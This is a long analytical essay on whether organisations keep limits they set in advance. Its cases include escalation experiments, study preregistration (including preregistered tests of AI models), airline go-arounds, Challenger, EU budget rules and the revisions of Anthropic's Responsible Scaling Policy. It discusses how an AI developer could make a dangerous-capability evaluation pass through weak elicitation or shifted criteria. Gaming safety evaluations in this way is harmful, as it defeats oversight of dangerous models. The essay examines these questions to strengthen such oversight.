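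Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) got a different result in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, which describes experiments where senior executives decided whether to withdraw a new product that was doing badly. The executives strongly preferred to carry on, and they distorted the information they received so that the launch looked more successful than it was. Neither better information nor asking the executives to commit to their own stopping rule at launch did much to reduce this bias.

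Two of the five remedies worked better, but neither removed the bias completely. One had the executives commit to an informed rule that came from somebody else, and the other brought in a new person to decide whether to stop.

Boulding and colleagues think the executives' own rules failed because accurate rules are hard to write for complicated situations. This might also explain why Simonson and Staw's targets did better, if their task was simpler. The partly naive planner had a similar difficulty when she set her own penalty too low. If this explanation is right, whether a board knows enough to write a good danger threshold matters more than whether it is sincere when it writes one.

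Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports bringing in a fresh decision-maker, but it is weaker. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross*, tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support. McNamara (2002) cites data from banks, where a change of top managers led to the abandonment of bad commitments, and an experiment in which closer monitoring had a similar effect. But banks may replace managers because they have already decided to clean up their loans, in which case the new manager would not be the whole cause.

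A new person has no earlier decision to defend, but someone who takes over the AI company's launch decision that Monday still faces pressure from waiting customers and a rival's product on sale. A rule from outside the company might help more with that pressure. Any rule that takes effect at a particular rating also gives whoever assigns the rating a reason to keep it just below that level.

### Registering a study before it starts

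Scientists can also change their criteria after seeing the data. Nosek and colleagues (2017), in *Preregistration revolution*, imagine a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes and then decides that the one that improved was the most relevant. If the treatment does nothing and each outcome has an independent 5 per cent chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The researcher and her readers still believe she is using a 5 per cent standard.

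Researchers can go on adjusting their analyses to get the results they want for years. Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University became famous for findings such as the claim that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators later found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until it got a significant result (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*). Journals retracted 18 papers, and Wansink resigned. The problem went well beyond one laboratory. In a large replication project from 2015, 97 per cent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*).

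Studies registered in advance seem to report fewer positive results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that large, publicly funded American trials of heart treatments found a benefit much less often after 2000, when such trials began to register their main outcome in advance. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that registered reports in psychology, which journals accept before the results are known, confirmed their hypotheses far less often than ordinary papers. Vaccaro cites this and other work as early evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

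Neither comparison was an experiment, and both have other possible explanations. Heart patients were getting better standard care by 2000, which left a new drug less room to help, and researchers may already have tested the most promising treatments. In psychology, researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and those with shaky hypotheses have more to gain from a journal that promises to publish whatever they find. Many of the early registered reports also tried to replicate findings that people already doubted.

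That promise also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because ordinary journals have tended to reject null results. Registered reports can therefore differ from ordinary papers even if nobody in either group moved their criteria. Only part of the difference is relevant to whether setting criteria in advance stops evaluators from moving them.

The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre, made a more direct check by comparing what researchers registered with what they published. It covered 67 trials that appeared in five leading medical journals over a few months in 2015 and 2016. In 58 of them, the team found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal, such as a registered outcome missing from the paper or an added one not identified as new. The journals published 23 of the letters. Anyone could have read the registrations at any time, but editors and reviewers had evidently not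 compared them with the papers.

The amount of detail in a registration also matters. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. If researchers adjust their analyses until they get a significant result, too many results will fall just past the threshold for significance. Registered studies looked no better on this measure than unregistered ones, but those that also had a complete analysis plan, which sets out in advance how the researchers will treat the data, did look better. This may be because careful researchers are more likely to write such plans. But the result is also what one would expect, because a registration that includes only a topic and a general hypothesis leaves nearly every later choice open. An AI framework has the same weakness if it lists a danger level without specifying which test and what score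 would establish it.

Researchers often violate detailed plans too, according to the philosophy paper *The Problem of New Evidence*. The paper argues that trying out many analyses is only sometimes harmful. A scientist who discovers a broken instrument halfway through should depart from her plan. Vaccaro accepts departures if researchers disclose and justify them, and suggests writing foreseeable ones into the plan. For example, researchers might plan to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if a model gets more than 90 per cent of the pilot questions right.

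### Letting someone else apply the rule

In a long medical trial, the results arrive gradually, and somebody has to decide whether to stop early. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme when the treatment does nothing, is below 0.05. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, their chance of a false alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

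A stopping boundary fixes this by requiring much stronger evidence early in the trial. Under a common version that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979, a trial with five looks stops at the first only if the p-value is below about 0.000005. The limit is about 0.0013 at the second look and rises to about 0.041 at the last. Together, the limits keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

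The sponsor of a large trial usually has an independent data monitoring committee review the results while the trial is running. The committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product. They see the results for each treatment group, which the sponsor generally does not. If the results cross the boundary, the committee recommends stopping the trial.

By 2006, Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug, and about 15,000 patients were taking part in the main trial. The trial's monitoring committee found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. This difference passed the limit for deaths set in the trial's plan, and the committee recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial and dropped the drug within a day of being told.

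Pfizer's managers may have been as hopeful about torcetrapib as the executives in Boulding's experiments were about their product. But the death figures went to the committee rather than to them, so they had no chance to reinterpret the figures as they came in. By the time they had to decide, the outside committee had told them that the drug appeared to be killing people. Ignoring its advice would have been very hard to defend to a regulator whose approval Pfizer needed to sell the drug.

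Committees of this kind also partly solve the problem with Ulysses' rope, which holds whether the captain is tempted or has learned something new. Members treat the boundary as a guide, and can recommend continuing past it if, say, the deaths have an obvious unrelated cause. They can use their judgement because they aren't selling the product being tested. Their independence is limited, since the sponsor normally pays them and formally makes the final decision.

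### Pre-registered tests of AI models

Criteria set in advance held up best when the wording was specific, the original was on public record, somebody without a stake checked it against what happened, and anyone who wanted to depart from it had to do so openly. No study here varied all four conditions. The evidence is strongest for specific wording (Brodeur and colleagues) and for an outside rule or judge (the experiments with executives). A public record looks necessary, but the COMPare team found that it achieves little if nobody reads it.

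Evaluators of AI models badly need to fix their criteria in advance, because tests are easy to repeat and small choices can change the results. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 ways of testing whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, depending on the model, the wording and other reasonable choices.

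The economist John Horton and his colleagues see little benefit in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that pre-registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying again until they like the answer. Researchers could also try many versions first and register only the one that worked, so Vaccaro's template asks how many they tried beforehand. A researcher can lie about this, but having the answer on record makes lying riskier.

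*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each part of the test, the researchers locked a file containing their predictions, the exact prompts, the criteria for passing and the scripts that would judge the answers. They kept each criterion even if they later found a flaw in it, and any change to the file would show in its version history. The plan is very specific, but its protection depends on that history, which the owner of a repository can rewrite unless somebody else holds a copy.

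A trial closer to the AI company's threshold measured whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either language models or only the internet, then watched them attempt five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. They registered the trial before it began, and the statistical analysis plan after it began but before they could see which results belonged to which group.

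The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, was one of the two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. This resembles the arrangement for drug trials, except that a drug trial's boundary sets the result that should stop the trial, while this registration set how the researchers would measure the help that novices got. Each developer would still have to say how much help counts as crossing its own threshold.

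Thomas and colleagues went further and registered a study before the model they would use existed. They were concerned about scientists who use a language model to classify data and keep adjusting the instructions until they get the answer they want. Under their protocol, a scientist fixes everything in advance, then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The researchers tried the protocol on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written any of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. The researchers used 11 set-ups (combinations of instructions and settings) and counted a set-up as misleading if the models using it labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as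 AI-written or chose the second day at least 53 per cent of the time.

They registered all this on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Across the two tasks, set-ups had misled in seven cases on the previous model. In six of those cases, the set-up did not mislead on Grok 4.20.

The seven misleading cases came from GPT 5.4, which the registration had not listed among the earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this departure from the plan in a footnote and print all their results, which is the only reason readers can check whether it made the result look better. It did not, because set-ups had misled five times on the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, and none of those five cases carried over to Grok 4.20.

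The food task is weaker evidence than it appears. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31 per cent of attempts, so many of the misleading set-ups may have misled by chance, which would not carry over to the next model. The peer-review task is more informative. Across all the models, a set-up that misled on one also misled on the next in 6 of 23 cases (26 per cent), compared with 12 per cent of all usable results on that task. This suggests that part of the advantage from choosing a set-up carried over to the next model.

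A company that set the criteria for its danger test before it finished training a model would get some of the same protection, because its staff could not yet know which version of the test the model would fail. But an AI company builds the model, runs the test and chooses the date, while Thomas and colleagues had no control over Grok 4.20.

Guidance for AI evaluators has begun to recommend setting criteria in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds while designing a test, rather than debating them once it is under way. Experts would still decide by consensus whether a model exceeded the threshold, so the choice of experts matters. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators publicly register their thresholds, decision rules, permitted deviations and expected score before a test. Registering the expected score would make it harder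 for a company to blame a surprising result on the test.

In most science, registering criteria in advance mainly stops researchers from claiming an effect that isn't there, but an AI company testing its model for dangerous abilities would usually prefer to find nothing. Even if it had registered a passing score, it could get that result by giving the model poor instructions, few tools or little time. To prevent this, the company would also have to register the minimum effort its testers will make to elicit the ability, and let someone outside the company confirm that they made it.

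## How often do other high-stakes organisations override limits they set themselves?

If the AI company tests its model fairly and the score crosses the threshold, the directors still have to hold the model back. Airlines, NASA and European Union governments have all set limits in advance and then had to obey them under pressure from passengers, customers or voters. For airlines and governments, there are figures on how often they obeyed their limits.

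### Landing when the rules say to climb

Before landing, pilots must have the aircraft stable by a certain height, usually 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Stable means on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with wheels and flaps in position. If the aircraft isn't stable by then, most airlines require a go-around, in which the crew climb away and try again.

Crews hardly ever go around when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a Flight Safety Foundation report, cite earlier research in which 95 to 97 per cent of crews with an unstable approach carried on and landed. In later American data, from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), crews went around on 3 per cent of unstable approaches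 between 2015 and 2018, and on only 16 per cent of the most extreme ones.

Most of these landings end well, so crews rarely see the harm the rule is meant to prevent. One exception was a crash at Resolute Bay in Arctic Canada, which only three people survived. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Recommendation A14-01* recounts that the aircraft came in high, fast and drifting to the right, but the crew continued the approach and began a go-around too late to avoid the ground.

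To find out why pilots continue, researchers surveyed 2,340 of them about a recent unstable approach. If a pilot had both landed from one and gone around in the previous five years, the researchers chose at random which event the pilot would describe. This makes it less likely that the two sets of accounts differ only because the pilots do.

Pilots describing a landing remembered the approach as less risky, rating the danger at 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 among those describing a go-around. Across the whole survey, 13 per cent of pilots describing a landing recalled someone urging the crew to go around, compared with 56 per cent of those describing a go-around.

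Pilots rated their own experience as the biggest influence on the decision to land, at 2.7 on a four-point scale. They rated pressure from colleagues at 1.8, commercial pressure at 1.6 and pressure from the company at just over 1. Pilots may underestimate such pressure, as the advisers in the company-valuation experiment underestimated the effect of their role. But the answers also fit a simpler explanation, that skilled crews land because they believe they can fix the problem before touchdown, and they usually can.

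Many pilots regretted landing. Those who landed averaged 4.2 on a six-point scale of agreement that they should have decided differently, compared with 1.4 for those who had gone around. Blajev and Curtis doubt that pilots foresee this regret while deciding, when it might change what they do.

Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots find the limits unrealistic. In the survey, pilots thought an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500. However, pilots who described landing from an unstable approach rated their agreement with their company's policy at 4.2 out of 6 on average, almost the same as those who described a go-around. Disbelief in the rule therefore does little to explain who broke it. Blajev and Curtis suspect that this disbelief is partly a rationalisation, which pilots then carry into their next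 unstable approach.

The pilots have a point about safety, because a go-around carries its own risks. Crews report that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Going around from every slightly unstable approach might not be the safest policy.

Managers seemed largely unaware of the problem. In a parallel survey of 128 airline managers, 54 estimated how often their own crews complied, and their average estimate was 34 per cent. A few may have been right, since a couple of airlines told the researchers that their compliance was close to 100 per cent. But many airlines' monitoring systems alert managers only when a crew has broken more than one criterion, although the rules usually require a go-around after one. Managers could therefore believe that crews were following the rule because the system did not report most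 breaches.

### Moving the limit

One response to widespread non-compliance is to change the rule. Smith (2018), in *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project*, describes a version in which the aircraft should be stable at 500 feet and must be stable at 300. Crews would then have time to correct a small problem, and go-arounds would be mandatory for fewer, more dangerous approaches.

Air Canada adopted a similar system as the Covid-19 pandemic began. It kept its targets at 1,000 and 500 feet but set the compulsory go-around at 200 feet. According to Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, the rate of landings from unstable approaches then fell from 1.10 to 0.36. That is a drop of about two-thirds, although the airline gives it as 74 per cent. Some of the drop may come from the lower limit, because an approach that is unstable at 500 feet but settles by 200 no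 longer breaks the rule.

The airline's rate of long flares, in which an aircraft floats too far down the runway before touching down, also fell by about two-thirds, and high-speed landings fell by 80 per cent. Moving the go-around limit would not by itself change either figure, but the pandemic could have affected both, and the airline had no comparison group.

Porter Airlines, a smaller Canadian carrier, focused on what the crew say to each other. The pilot who was not flying used to stay silent at 500 feet unless calling for a go-around. That pilot must now announce at both 500 and 100 feet that the aircraft is stable, or name what is wrong. The airline also promised not to blame crews for going around. Gronlund reports in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes* that go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights.

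That is a large increase from a very low base. Across the industry, about 35 to 40 approaches per 1,000 are unstable. If Porter's share was similar, even the higher rate would account for only about one in twenty of its unstable approaches. Gronlund gives no compliance rate, and some crews presumably used the callouts to correct the approach instead, which they are partly meant for.

### The night before Challenger

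Early in the afternoon of 27 January 1986, NASA called off that day's launch of the space shuttle Challenger because of strong crosswinds. It planned to try again the next morning, when forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C).

The forecast worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between sections of each booster. Cold makes the rubber stiffer, so the seals might close the gap too slowly to stop hot gas from escaping. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past some of them.

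That evening, Thiokol's staff held a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the call from participants' testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He later testified that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that waiting for 53°F might have meant waiting until April.

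Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

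The shuttle exploded 73 seconds after launch, Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts, with seven people aboard. All of them died.

Lund said he changed his mind because what he had to prove had changed. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, it had to show that they were not, and it couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that it was impossible to prove every seal would fail, because most of them did not. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses. An AI company could reverse a threshold in the same way, without changing its wording, by asking its testers to prove that a model is dangerous.

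The 53°F limit is an imperfect example of an override, because Thiokol had proposed it only that evening. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which gave Mulloy some reason to question the limit. Even Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who opposed the launch, understood why NASA objected to 53°F. But he could not understand why NASA would accept a launch below 40°F, the bottom of the range for which the booster was supposedly qualified, and he doubted that all its parts had qualified even at 40°F.

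A clearer override had begun months earlier. In July 1985, after a main seal failed on a flight, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

### Gradual acceptance or pressure to launch

In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers slowly came to accept damage to the seals that the design had never allowed for. She calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Each safe return made the damage look more normal, so the people who approved the next flight believed they were following the rules. Testimony from Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, fits her account. He found that the booster team had not classed seal erosion as an anomaly, so it never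 entered the system meant to flag anomalies to him.

Other accounts put more weight on the schedule and on Thiokol's dependence on NASA. The Presidential Commission, often called the Rogers Commission, titled a chapter of its report "Pressures on the System" and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly also thought the managers were under a lot of pressure. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had affected him much, and said the private discussion had brought out an important point about tests in which badly cut seals still held.

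Pressure better explains the half-hour reversal, because Thiokol already had the test results and reconsidered them only after its customer objected. Vaughan's account better explains why six waivers alarmed so few people, and why Mulloy could treat 24 flights, several with damaged seals, as evidence of safety. The two explanations call for different precautions. An AI company could protect a decision from launch-week pressure by giving it to someone with no stake in the launch. That would help less if this person, like everyone else involved, had learned to see worrying test results as normal.

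Her account also raises a difficulty for Air Canada's reform. Lowering a limit that people often break may correct a badly chosen rule or make the deviance official. An airline can check by looking at its daily landings. NASA had far fewer flights to learn from and took their safe return as reassurance.

### Deficits, debts and the countries that break the rules

In the late 1990s, EU governments agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of GDP and their debts below 60 per cent, or falling towards it. This agreement, the Stability and Growth Pact, later gained limits on spending growth and on the budget balance adjusted for booms and recessions. If a country breaks the deficit rule, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose corrective steps and, for countries that use the euro, eventually fines, but national finance ministers, meeting in the Council, decide whether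 to adopt these proposals.

In November 2003, the Commission proposed tougher steps against France and Germany, which both had deficits above the limit. The Council refused and put the proceedings on hold. There was an economic case for leniency, since spending cuts can deepen a downturn, but the ministers were also judging colleagues whose leniency they might one day need. The EU's highest court later annulled the Council's decision, but governments rewrote the rules in 2005, and the new rules made more allowance for downturns.

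The European Fiscal Board, the EU's advisory budget watchdog, compares each country's finances with the EU's four main budget rules in its *Compliance Tracker*. The tracker ignores most of the legal exceptions, so a country can break a rule by this measure without breaking the law. From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in just over half of cases. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland complied in about two-thirds or more, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France complied in a third or less. The averages include years before some of the rules existed or some countries had joined, so not every failure to comply was a broken promise.

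Compliance was also a poor predictor of how a country would cope with a crisis. In 2007, more than 80 per cent of member states met the deficit and debt rules, helped by strong tax revenues. Far fewer met the rules that adjust for a strong economy. The financial crisis then pushed deficits and debts up sharply.

Since 2011, the EU has tolerated deviations of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP from two of its fiscal rules. Countries that deviated from those rules after that tended to do so by about the full margin, which suggests that governments treated it as extra room to spend. If an AI company allows itself a small margin above a threshold, its models could also end up near the top of that margin.

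Countries that set up independent budget watchdogs before 2011 had compliance scores about 20 percentage points higher than those that set them up later. The watchdogs may not have caused the difference, because countries with more effective governments also tend to comply more, and a government that already wants to control its budget may be more likely to create a watchdog. López-Villavicencio (2024) similarly finds that countries can achieve better budget discipline without strong fiscal rules.

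An independent watchdog can also have little power. Gordo argues in *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules* that the small role of such bodies threatens the credibility of the rules the EU adopted in 2024. The European Fiscal Board can criticise the Commission but cannot overrule it. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reports that the Board gave a mixed verdict in October 2025 on the move to the new rules, and that the Commission had relaxed its surveillance during that period. Less than five months later, the Board complained that the Commission was applying the rules too mechanically.

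The 2024 reform also made the debt rule easier to meet. Under the old rule, a country had to cut the part of its debt above 60 per cent of GDP by a twentieth each year, on average. For a country with debt at 140 per cent, that meant a cut of 4 percentage points a year. The European Fiscal Board now counts the same country as compliant if its debt falls by 1 point.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Unstable approaches | Challenger | EU budget rules |
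|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | The airline, usually following industry guidance | NASA's booster manager set the launch constraint; Thiokol's engineers proposed 53°F | EU governments together |
| Who judges a breach? | The crew at the time; the airline afterwards, if it checks | The same booster manager, who could waive the constraint | The Commission proposes, and national ministers decide |
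| What does a breach cost? | Usually nothing; sometimes a reprimand; rarely, a crash | Nothing on six flights, then seven lives | Fines are possible, but in 2016 ministers set those for Spain and Portugal at zero |
| Do people believe the limit is achievable? | Partly: pilots accept the policy but think they can correct problems lower down | Mulloy thought 53°F might ground the shuttle until April | Less so for heavily indebted countries, whose debt target the EU later eased |

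In all three cases, the people who judged the breach would have shared the inconvenience of obeying the limit, or answered to others who would. Breaches also usually had only minor consequences at the time. The AI company's directors are in much the same position.

These features cannot be the whole explanation, because organisations with similar rules behave very differently. Finland and France agreed to the same deficit limit but differed widely in how well they kept to it. A couple of airlines reported near-perfect compliance in an industry where average compliance is 3 per cent. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found that compliance varied widely between American carriers, but could not tell whether training, culture or something else was responsible.

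We can't estimate an override rate from Challenger. Investigators examined that teleconference because the launch killed seven people. If Thiokol had held firm and NASA had waited for a warmer day, few people outside the two organisations would have heard of the 53°F limit. Limits that people obey leave few records. The crosswind decision earlier on the day of the teleconference is remembered mainly because of the disaster that followed. A collection of famous overrides therefore makes organisations look less reliable than they are.

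The airline and budget figures avoid this problem because they include cases in which nothing went wrong, but the airline figure depends heavily on what one counts. About 97 per cent of all approaches in the American data were stable, so pilots nearly always met the limit. When they missed it, they nearly always ignored the instruction for what to do next.

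## What did AI developers say they would do, and how did the promises change?

The nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show what the company expected to do about a dangerous model and how that expectation changed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind. By then, it had not yet had to choose between keeping that promise and remaining competitive.

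### The first promise and its footnote

The September 2023 version of Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left higher levels largely undefined. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

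A footnote in the policy contained an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The example they cite from the policy is "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, when AI could help to prevent it.

Anthropic already had OpenAI and Google as rivals when it wrote this. If it had expected ordinary competition to weaken its resolve, it would probably have written a wider exception, as it did thirteen months later. Under version 2.0, the rival no longer had to be a bad actor. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then press the US government to regulate. The opening page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still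 described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead of relying on tests named in advance, staff had to make a case that the model was still well short of the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new rule favoured caution because it required staff to show that a model was safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. But it removed much of the protection that comes from settling the criteria before anyone sees a result.

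Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In October 2024, it used the log to admit four lapses during the first year. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, but they made the rules easier to keep, as Air Canada's lower go-around height did.

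| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the escape clause; drops tests named in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests early |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
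| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied promise to pause; adds public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefine the threshold for automated AI research twice; adjust outside review and who sees the full risk reports |

### Two changes before a launch

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model Anthropic launched with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic revised the policy twice in the eight weeks before the release. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Version 2.1 dropped that promise, with Anthropic saying it was unnecessarily complex because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Anthropic could now launch an ASL-3 model without having said which tests would show that a later model needed more safeguards.

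Version 2.2 took effect eight days before the launch. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which kinds of thieves Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model.

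That reasoning may well be right, but little of it seems to depend on anything Anthropic learned that spring. When a company narrows a standard days before having to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or had realized it would not meet the original standard.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version no longer describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so it also drops the implied promise to pause. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

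The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter and include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments under the old policy.

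Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must both approve the report. Review by an independent expert is required only if the report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version.

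A third document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. It set a deadline of January 2027 and wrote that it had moderate confidence of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026.

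This forecast is better specified than most because it gives a date, a measure and a rough level of confidence. However, Anthropic graded it, and reaching the goal did not require the company to give up anything to a rival. In that respect, the goal is more like the shoppers' home projects than like holding back a product.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the old policy led it to build better safeguards, because staff had to treat them as requirements for a launch. It hopes the Roadmap will create similar pressure. That seems optimistic, because Anthropic can miss a Roadmap goal and launch anyway. The company expects that missing a goal would reflect badly on it, and this penalty is roughly the one the partly naive planner chose.

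The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated it as current in mid-November, two days after Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Since version 3.1, the policy has made clear that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks this is right. In the current text, the company also writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it, but this does not commit it to a pause.

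### Tied to the mast

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company stops while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do research on the most capable models. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, made the same argument. He told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes.

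Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and is married to Anthropic's president, had sought the change for about a year. He says that he always expected the company to revise the first policy, perhaps beyond recognition, and that version 3.0 corrects flaws in the original design. One flaw, he says, was that the promise to pause put pressure on the people assessing a model's risks. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

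Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says that Anthropic's employees gave him that impression themselves. He had been asking them about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, which he thought the company had broken. By his account, they told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy was different, because it was explicit and bound the company in advance, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. They said that the details might change as the company learned more, but did not say that the promise depended on what rivals did. Habryka exempts Karnofsky, whose statements to him he describes as consistent.

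This account relies on one man's memory of private conversations, but Karnofsky's concession makes it more believable. Williams and Freund agree that many people thought the promise to pause was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended such policies in 2023, maintains that the old version made it very clear when the company would pause. He considers whether Anthropic might rewrite the policy a separate question. His critics reply that a commitment isn't a promise if the company can change it at any time.

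Anthropic's old policy was much easier to escape than the savings accounts in the Philippines, whose owners could not change the terms after signing. Under the current rules, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice.

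Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also thanks the company for admitting beforehand that it would not keep its promises. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

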